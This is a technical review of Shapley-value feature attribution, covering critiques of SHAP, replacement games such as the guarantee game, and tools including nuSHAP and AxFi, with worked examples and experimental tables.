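Some practitioners decide which features a model needs by keeping those with high Shapley values and dropping the rest. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, argue that the axioms can work against this goal. In one of their examples, three passengers who live along the same road would pay 3, 7 and 10 for a taxi if they travelled alone, while a shared taxi costs as much as its longest ride. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, because all three passengers split the first 3, the two who stay on split the next 4, and the last passenger pays the final 3 alone.

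This is a sensible way to share a fare. But suppose the players are features, and the value of a set is how well it predicts some outcome. The third feature alone achieves the full 10, so we could drop the other two without making the prediction worse. They still score 1 and 3, because the formula also counts the orders in which they arrive before the third feature.

*MinShap* (2026) gives an example of the same kind with random variables. X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with independent noise added at each step. On their own, the variables explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, like fares of 1, 2 and 3 in the taxi problem. Averaging their contributions over the six orders gives 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, although X₁ and X₂ add nothing once X₃ is known. The smallest contributions they make in any order are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly identify X₁ and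 X₂ as redundant in this example.

Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two identical features achieve 8, whether used alone or together, and an unrelated feature adds 2 to any set it joins. The identical features have Shapley values of 4 each, and the unrelated one has a value of 2. Keeping the top two achieves 8, while keeping one of the identical features and the unrelated one achieves 10.

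*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves a stronger result about the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. A variable outside this set can have a larger Shapley value than all the variables inside it combined. Repeatedly removing the variable with the lowest Shapley value would then discard necessary variables before the redundant one.

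All of these calculations are exact, so the objection survives. But it applies to feature selection, a narrower task than explaining predictions, and Lundberg and Lee have accepted part of it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which they wrote with Ian Covert, says that feature selection produces a set of features, not an allocation of credit, so the Shapley axioms do not apply to it directly. Changing the game can help. In tests by Fryer and colleagues, SAGE, which applies Shapley's formula to a model's predictive performance, did better than SHAP. But the taxi example already measures predictive performance, so that change doesn't remove the credit for redundant features.

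Statisticians have also questioned the axioms more generally. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the importance of features should be additive when the features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) repeats the complaint that the numbers correspond to no tangible property, such as a percentage of variance explained. This complaint is weaker against SHAP scores for single predictions, which are in the same units as the prediction and add up to the difference between that prediction and a baseline.

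### Were the earlier critics attacking the software?

We can now check the claim by Létoffé and colleagues that most of the limitations found in eleven earlier papers can be attributed to existing tools.

Merrick and Taly's paper, one of the eleven, is hard to reconcile with the claim. They calculated scores for two small models that recommend whether a removals company should hire an applicant, given the applicant's sex and lifting ability. One model hires all men, and the other hires only men who are good at lifting. In the data, everyone who is good at lifting is a man. These are the exact scores for a man who is good at lifting:

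| Rule for absent features | Hires all men: sex | Hires all men: lifting | Hires men who lift: sex | Hires men who lift: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Interventional | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All inputs equally likely | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Merrick and Taly stress that the methods disagree "even when evaluated exactly" and trace the differences to the games the methods use. For the model that hires all men, the conditional scores make lifting ability look as important as sex, which could hide the discrimination from an auditor.

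They also criticise the estimates. For a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, they compared one prediction with 100 background inputs and got a 95 per cent confidence interval of −36 to 15 for the score of the hour of day. With the whole test set as background, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1. The wide interval is a tool fault that more data fixes. But even a precise average near zero can mislead, because positive and negative scores cancel. The hour had the largest score in absolute size against more than 60 per cent of the individual background inputs.

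Campbell and colleagues (2022) come closest to criticising the software. In *Exact Shapley values for local and model-true explanations of decision tree ensembles*, they argue that both theoretical and implementation choices affect the scores, and they offer an exact method that follows how the trees make predictions. The table sorts their paper and four others from the list by what each criticises.

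| Work | Target | Main objection | With perfect software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Game, axioms, use | Scores change when a copy joins the game, and they don't tell people what to change | Remains |
| Sundararajan and Najmi | Game | Different games give different scores, and the conditional game can credit ignored features | Remains |
| Merrick and Taly | Game, estimation | Exact scores differ between methods, and users can't see the sampling error | Remains for the game, disappears for estimation |
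| Fryer and colleagues | Axioms, use | Redundant features get credit | Remains |
| Campbell and colleagues | Game, algorithm | Scores for tree ensembles depend on choices that may not match the model | Remains for the game, disappears for the algorithm |

None of the five relies only on a fault in the code or the estimates. At least two more of the eleven papers also concern the theory. Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, recommend a different way to divide up a game, and *Shapley Residuals* (2021), by Kumar and others, measures the limits of the Shapley value as an explanation. That makes seven of the eleven, so the claim is wrong about most of the papers cited for it. Van den Broeck and colleagues found the best-documented tool fault, an error in TreeSHAP, but their paper is not among the eleven.

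Huang and Marques-Silva did add a new kind of evidence in 2023, since none of the five papers in the table tested exact scores against minimal sufficient sets. But they were not the first to find fault with exact scores. Létoffé and colleagues themselves blame the characteristic function for the failures they describe, much as Merrick and Taly had done in 2019.

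## Is the fault in Shapley's formula or in the game it is applied to?

An exact score depends on both Shapley's formula and the characteristic function that defines the game, so either could be at fault when the score misleads. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva rejected the use of Shapley values to explain predictions altogether. But since 2024, working with Létoffé, they have kept the formula and replaced the characteristic function.

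### How the diagnosis changed

In February 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva considered whether a different characteristic function could repair the scores, and thought it unlikely for computational reasons. For deterministic, decomposable circuits, exact SHAP scores are easy to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete. A repaired score would be 0 for irrelevant features and only for those, so a fast way to compute it would also be a fast way to decide relevancy. They concluded that, unless P equals NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve), either no repair existed or no fast algorithm could compute it.

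Their July preprint of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a broader verdict, calling Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed", along with every tool built on them. It suggests this may be because every coalition is acceptable in game theory, but in explainability "some sets of features should not be considered". The preprint doesn't specify which sets.

In 2024, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the failures solely to the characteristic function. The 2025 paper *The Explanation Game* argues that the earlier results don't rule out Shapley values in explainability, though it accepts that they might appear to.

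The change is smaller than it sounds. In the 2023 papers, "Shapley values for explainability" meant Shapley's formula applied to one particular game, the model's expected output given the known features, so the criticism was always of the formula and the game together. Létoffé and colleagues also confirmed the prediction about computing time by proving that their repaired scores are NP-hard to compute for the same circuits. The main change was that they now thought a slow repair was worth having.

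### Could a different formula have repaired the scores?

Two small models show that a new formula alone can't make the scores reflect relevancy, at least if it is still a weighted average of the changes a feature makes when it joins each coalition. With two features, a feature joins either first, with weight w, or second, with weight 1 − w. Shapley's formula sets w = 1/2.

For the model x₁ AND x₂ at the instance (0, 1), with uniform inputs, x₂ is irrelevant. It raises the expected output by 1/4 if it joins first and changes nothing if it joins second, so its score is w/4, where w is the weight on its contribution when it joins first. To respect relevancy, this score must be 0, so w must be 0. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 1), either feature alone guarantees the output, so both are relevant. Each again adds 1/4 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each scores w/4. These scores must not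 be 0, so no value of w works for both models.

Anyone who requires scores to respect relevancy therefore has to change the game or use a very different kind of formula, but those who reject that standard don't have this reason to change the game.

### Two replacement games

Both replacements start from a similarity function, σ, which returns 1 for an input if the model's output matches the prediction being explained (to within the tolerance δ, for numerical outputs) and 0 otherwise. The new games are:

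- Same-prediction game: vₛ(S) = E[ σ(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- Guarantee game: vₐ(S) = 1 if vₛ(S) = 1, and 0 otherwise

The same-prediction game assigns each coalition of features the probability that the prediction stays the same when only those features are known. The guarantee game assigns 1 to sufficient coalitions and 0 to all others, including one that preserves the prediction for all but one input in a million. Shapley's formula then divides the total value of either game among the features in the usual way.

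In the α tree with α = 1/4, the decisive feature x₁ scored 0 in the original game and the irrelevant feature x₂ scored 1/4. In the guarantee game, the empty coalition and {x₂} have value 0, while {x₁} and the full set have value 1. Adding x₁ to a coalition always raises its value by 1, and adding x₂ never changes it, so x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

The guarantee game always gives an irrelevant feature a score of 0. Any sufficient set that includes the feature contains a minimal sufficient set, and by definition an irrelevant feature is in no minimal sufficient set, so the larger set would be sufficient without it. A relevant feature always scores above 0 because it completes at least one minimal sufficient set, and fixing another feature never destroys a guarantee, so there are no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones.

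A feature's score in this game is the probability that it completes the guarantee when we fix the features one by one in random order. Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik used the same calculation in 1954 to measure the power of voters, where a voter is critical if they turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues argue in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (2024) that SHAP scores go wrong because they don't account for whether a feature is critical in this sense. In the guarantee game, a coalition contributes to a feature's score only if adding the feature turns it from insufficient to sufficient, which gives a precise meaning to the 2023 remark about sets that should not count.

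Létoffé and colleagues require a game to have these properties:

- Value independence: changing the model's other outputs must not change the scores, as long as none of them becomes equal to the prediction. (A weaker version covers only one-to-one relabelling.)
- Numerical neutrality: the game must also work when the outputs are names of classes instead of numbers.
- Compliance with relevancy: a feature scores 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

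The original game has none of these properties. The same-prediction game has the first two, and the guarantee game has all three. But compliance with relevancy is the critics' own standard written as an axiom, so satisfying it isn't independent evidence for the guarantee game. Value independence is also contestable, because it prevents a score from depending on how far the output would move.

### Keeping the software and changing the definition

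sSHAP runs the ordinary SHAP software on the similarity function, so it estimates scores for the same-prediction game. Létoffé and colleagues compared sSHAP with SHAP on every possible input to six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs. They recorded a mismatch if an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one.

| Tree | Possible inputs | Mismatches with SHAP | Mismatches with sSHAP |
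|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 16 | 11 | 0 |
| 2b | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 3a | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| 3b | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| 4a | 24 | 15 | 0 |
| 4b | 24 | 4 | 0 |

SHAP produced 43 mismatches over 112 inputs. We can't infer from this how common mismatches are in general, because Huang and Marques-Silva had already used these trees as examples of misleading scores. But the same software produced mismatches with one game and not with the other, so the game is the most likely cause. Computing exact scores for both games would rule out estimation error, and would take only moments for trees this small.

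The result doesn't extend to models that answer yes or no. When such a model predicts 1, the similarity function is identical to the model, and when it predicts 0, the similarity function is the model with its answers swapped. The same-prediction game therefore gives the original scores, with their signs reversed when the prediction is 0, so every ranking failure by absolute score that Huang and Marques-Silva counted among the four-variable Boolean functions remains. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that this game inherits the known problems of Boolean classifiers, but leave to future work whether some of those problems can occur. Their own proposition that the similarity function and the model coincide shows that they can.

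In an example from Huang and Marques-Silva, the model returns x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 1, 1), the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, so all three features are relevant. But the original score of x₁ is 0, because x₁ only switches between two interchangeable features and its effects cancel. The table compares this switch model with the α tree and the four-feature gate model, in which only the gate is irrelevant.

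| Model | Original game | Same-prediction game | Guarantee game |
|---|---|---|---|
| α tree (α = 1/4): x₁, x₂ | 0, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Switch model: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 0, 3/8, 1/8 | 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
| Gate model: gate, each other feature | 0.17, −0.12 | −0.17, 0.12 | 0, 1/3 |

Only the guarantee game gets all three right by the standard of relevancy. The same-prediction game does make the gate model's signs easier to read, because a positive score now always means a feature favours the prediction.

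### SHAP against nuSHAP

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé built nuSHAP to use the guarantee game on larger models. It fixes features in many random orders and counts how often each one completes the guarantee. An irrelevant feature never does, so its estimate is exactly 0 however few orders nuSHAP samples. A relevant feature can also get 0 if the sample misses every order in which that feature completes the guarantee.

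Checking a guarantee over all possible inputs is too slow for a complex model, so nuSHAP checks it over a sample. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction as the instance. With n sampled inputs and m features, one check takes time at most proportional to m × n.

*The Explanation Game* compared SHAP with nuSHAP on eleven datasets in January 2025, and Létoffé and colleagues repeated the figures in their 2026 overview. SHAP used the full training data as background, except for MNIST (images of handwritten digits), where it used a reduced set. It used its exact explainer for logistic regression and decision trees, its permutation explainer for nearest-neighbour models, and its sampling explainer for boosted trees and a convolutional neural network. The experimenters gave nuSHAP the inputs that SHAP had sampled,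 so both tools worked from the same data. The comparison covered 50 instances from each tabular dataset and 20 from MNIST.

They compared the tools' rankings by rank-biased overlap. This measure takes the share of features that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, and so on up to their top five, then adds up these shares with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. In the table, the column for random rankings is calculated from this formula. The other columns give the experiment's results, with SHAP's features ordered by signed score.

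| Dataset (features) | Model | Mean overlap | Overlap of random rankings | Seconds, SHAP | Seconds, nuSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (14) | Logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral (6) | Logistic regression | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris (4) | Decision tree | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 (6) | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect4 (42) | Nearest neighbours | 0.21 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
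| spambase (57) | Nearest neighbours | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf (44) | Nearest neighbours | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 (166) | Boosted trees | 0.12 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 (85) | Boosted trees | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna (180) | Boosted trees | 0.17 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST (784) | Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

Both papers' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools fits MNIST but is wrong for most of the table. On spambase the overlap is more than ten times what random rankings would produce, and on iris the tools mostly agree. The mean overlaps were 0.53 on corral and 0.70 on mux6, which offer the cleanest comparison because nuSHAP's sample included nearly all 64 possible inputs.

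*The Explanation Game* also treats it as surprising that the overlap never reached 1. The standard formula can't reach 1 when it is cut off after five places, because the weights add up to only 31/32. Identical lists therefore score 0.97, or 0.94 on iris, which has only four features. Those were the highest values recorded on mux6 and iris, respectively, so SHAP and nuSHAP put the top features in exactly the same order on at least one instance of each.

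Even the zero on MNIST has more than one possible cause. The guarantee game's scores add up to 1, so they average about 0.0013 over 784 pixels. The experimenters set nuSHAP to keep each estimate within 0.0015 of its exact value with 98.5 per cent probability, a margin larger than the average score. Unless a few pixels hold much of the credit, nuSHAP's top five could be largely noise. On dna, the sign of SHAP's scores matters more. When the experimenters ranked SHAP's features by absolute score, the mean overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.43.

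The two methods also had similar run times. The guarantee tool was faster on six datasets and slower on five, but it could reuse inputs that SHAP had already generated.

These comparisons can't show which ranking is right. *The Explanation Game* counts the differences against SHAP because nuSHAP is "guaranteed not to mislead", meaning that its scores can't conflict with relevancy. But the guarantee only ensures that irrelevant features score 0. It doesn't determine how relevant features should rank among themselves, so SHAP could disagree with nuSHAP about all of the top five without ranking any irrelevant feature above a relevant one. The overlap figures don't separate disagreements about the order of relevant features from cases where SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Counting the irrelevant features that outranked relevant ones, as in the test on six trees, would have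 tested the criticism more directly.

### What the guarantee game gives up

The guarantee game does improve on a bare list of relevant features, because it shows which one matters most. In the earlier example, the model approves everyone with a high income unless all nineteen of their other features equal 1, so all twenty features are relevant for a high-income applicant whose other features are all 0. When the features are added in a random order, income completes the guarantee unless it comes first, so it scores 19/20 and each other feature scores 1/380.

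But the game would give the same scores if nearly everybody had a 1 for all nineteen other features, as long as every combination remained possible. The scores don't depend on differences among probabilities between 0 and 1, and they don't reflect the size or direction of effects. In the savings-scheme example, membership would still score 1 and debts 0 if indebted borrowers outside the scheme paid 60 per cent instead of 6. A manager can no longer use these scores to break down the gap between one branch's rates and the bank's average. In the meningitis example, a doctor would see that the missing petechiae score 0, but not that their absence counts against the diagnosis.

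Shapley's axioms still hold for the new game, but additivity no longer carries over to models. Suppose one model returns x₁, another returns x₂, and the instance is (1, 1). Features x₁ and x₂ score 1 and 0 for the first model, and 0 and 1 for the second. The model that adds their outputs returns 2. Only fixing both features guarantees that output, so each scores 1/2, whereas adding the separate scores would give each feature 1. A bank that combines two risk models by adding their outputs therefore can't explain the combined model by adding their scores.

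For numerical outputs, the scores also depend on the tolerance, and a small change in tolerance can move half the credit from one feature to another. Létoffé and colleagues choose δ = 0.5 for the α tree with α = 1/4. The output at (0, 1) is 3/2, exactly 0.5 above the prediction. Under their literal definition, it counts as similar, so x₂ = 1 also guarantees the prediction and the scores become 1/2 and 1/2. They evidently meant that input to count as different, and any δ below 0.5 gives 1 and 0. *The Explanation Game* adds another choice by allowing a tolerance for feature values, so that two slightly different incomes can count as the same.

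Heavy computation is needed mainly for exact scores. For models given as complete tables of inputs and outputs, an algorithm can compute them in time polynomial in the size of the table. For deterministic, decomposable circuits, an easy problem becomes NP-hard with the guarantee game but stays easy with the same-prediction game. Sampling avoids the exact calculation but weakens the guarantee. *The Explanation Game* concedes that explanations based on a sample may not fully reflect the model. If the sample contains few inputs that resemble the instance, a set of features can look sufficient because no sampled input contradicts it. In the comparison with SHAP, the sample came from SHAP's procedure, which combines values from different rows, so a combination that never occurs in reality could decide whether a set counts as sufficient. Using only the training data avoids such inputs but leaves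 larger gaps in the sample.

### Rival repairs

Other researchers responded to the 2023 results by leaving Shapley's formula behind. Jinqiang Yu and others proposed formal feature attribution, which scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. In a weighted version, a feature gets more credit from smaller sets. Gagan Biradar and others turned to power indices, which political scientists use to measure the influence of voters. As Létoffé and colleagues explain, the two approaches overlap:

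- The Holler–Packel index is the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature, as in Yu's unweighted score.
- The Deegan–Packel index divides each minimal sufficient set's credit equally among its members and averages over the sets, as in Yu's weighted score.
- The Responsibility index is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the feature.

All three give irrelevant features 0 and relevant features more than 0. They can still produce odd rankings, and Létoffé and colleagues give two examples. In the first, the minimal sufficient sets are {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. In the second, they are {1, 8} and ten sets of three, each of which contains feature 2. (One of the ten is printed twice; the table assumes that the duplicate stands for the missing pair, so that feature 2 suffices with any two of features 3 to 7.)

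| Score | First example: feature 1 | First example: feature 2 | Second example: feature 1 | Second example: feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler–Packel | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Responsibility | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Shapley, guarantee game | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

In the first example, Holler–Packel ranks feature 2 above feature 1, although feature 1 guarantees the prediction alone and feature 2 does so only with four other features. In the second, Responsibility ranks feature 1 above feature 2, because it depends only on the smallest set and not on the ten sets that contain feature 2. Létoffé and colleagues call the correct order "apparent" in both cases. Most readers would probably agree, but this is an appeal to intuition. Relevancy can't be used to choose between the rankings, since every feature in both examples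 is relevant.

A better argument for Shapley's formula is that it gives the same values for two equivalent descriptions of a prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the values are the same whether the game is defined by the minimal sets of features that guarantee the prediction or by the minimal sets that can alter it. Both descriptions carry the same information, so either could define a score. In the first example, the sets that can alter the prediction are {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {1, 5} and {1, 6, 7}. Feature 1 belongs to all five and feature 2 to only one, so counting these sets instead reverses the Holler–Packel ranking.

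In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, the same group (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) also criticizes the guarantee game. They call such all-or-nothing games coarse-grained because these games treat every insufficient set alike, even though one insufficient set may rule out most of the inputs that would change the prediction and another may rule out none.

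Their replacement, AxFi, counts those inputs. For each minimal set Y that can alter the prediction, let w be the number of inputs that do so by changing exactly the features in Y. A coalition earns w for every such set from which it fixes at least one feature, and the total is divided by the number of sets, k. Shapley's formula then reduces to

φᵢ = (1/k) Σ w / |Y|

where the sum covers the sets Y that contain feature i.

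In the example, any two of the three features guarantee the prediction, so each feature gets 1/3 in the guarantee game. The minimal sets that can alter the prediction are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, through one, four and two inputs respectively. AxFi therefore scores the features 5/6, 1/2 and 1. This restores some of the quantitative information lost in the guarantee game, while irrelevant features still score 0.

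Computing time varies enormously. On classification trees, Huang and colleagues computed AxFi about three to four times as fast as Yu's weighted score, and far faster than KernelSHAP. On boosted trees for the Vehicle dataset, both logic-based scores took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP, even with AxFi's weights estimated from 5,000 samples instead of counted exactly.

Huang and colleagues also compared the rankings on Recidivism, a dataset about released prisoners. AxFi and Yu's weighted score often ranked different features at the top, although both satisfy relevancy. For one person, AxFi, Yu's score and SHAP had the same top four features, including age and prior convictions, but not in the same order. Further down, Yu's score ranked months served above marital status, and AxFi ranked them the other way round. Low overlap between SHAP and nuSHAP is therefore weak evidence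 against SHAP, since two scores that both meet the critics' standard can differ in the same way.

Relevancy itself also limits all of these repairs. Each gives a score of 0 to the debts of the borrower in the savings scheme, although she can't lower her rate without clearing them.
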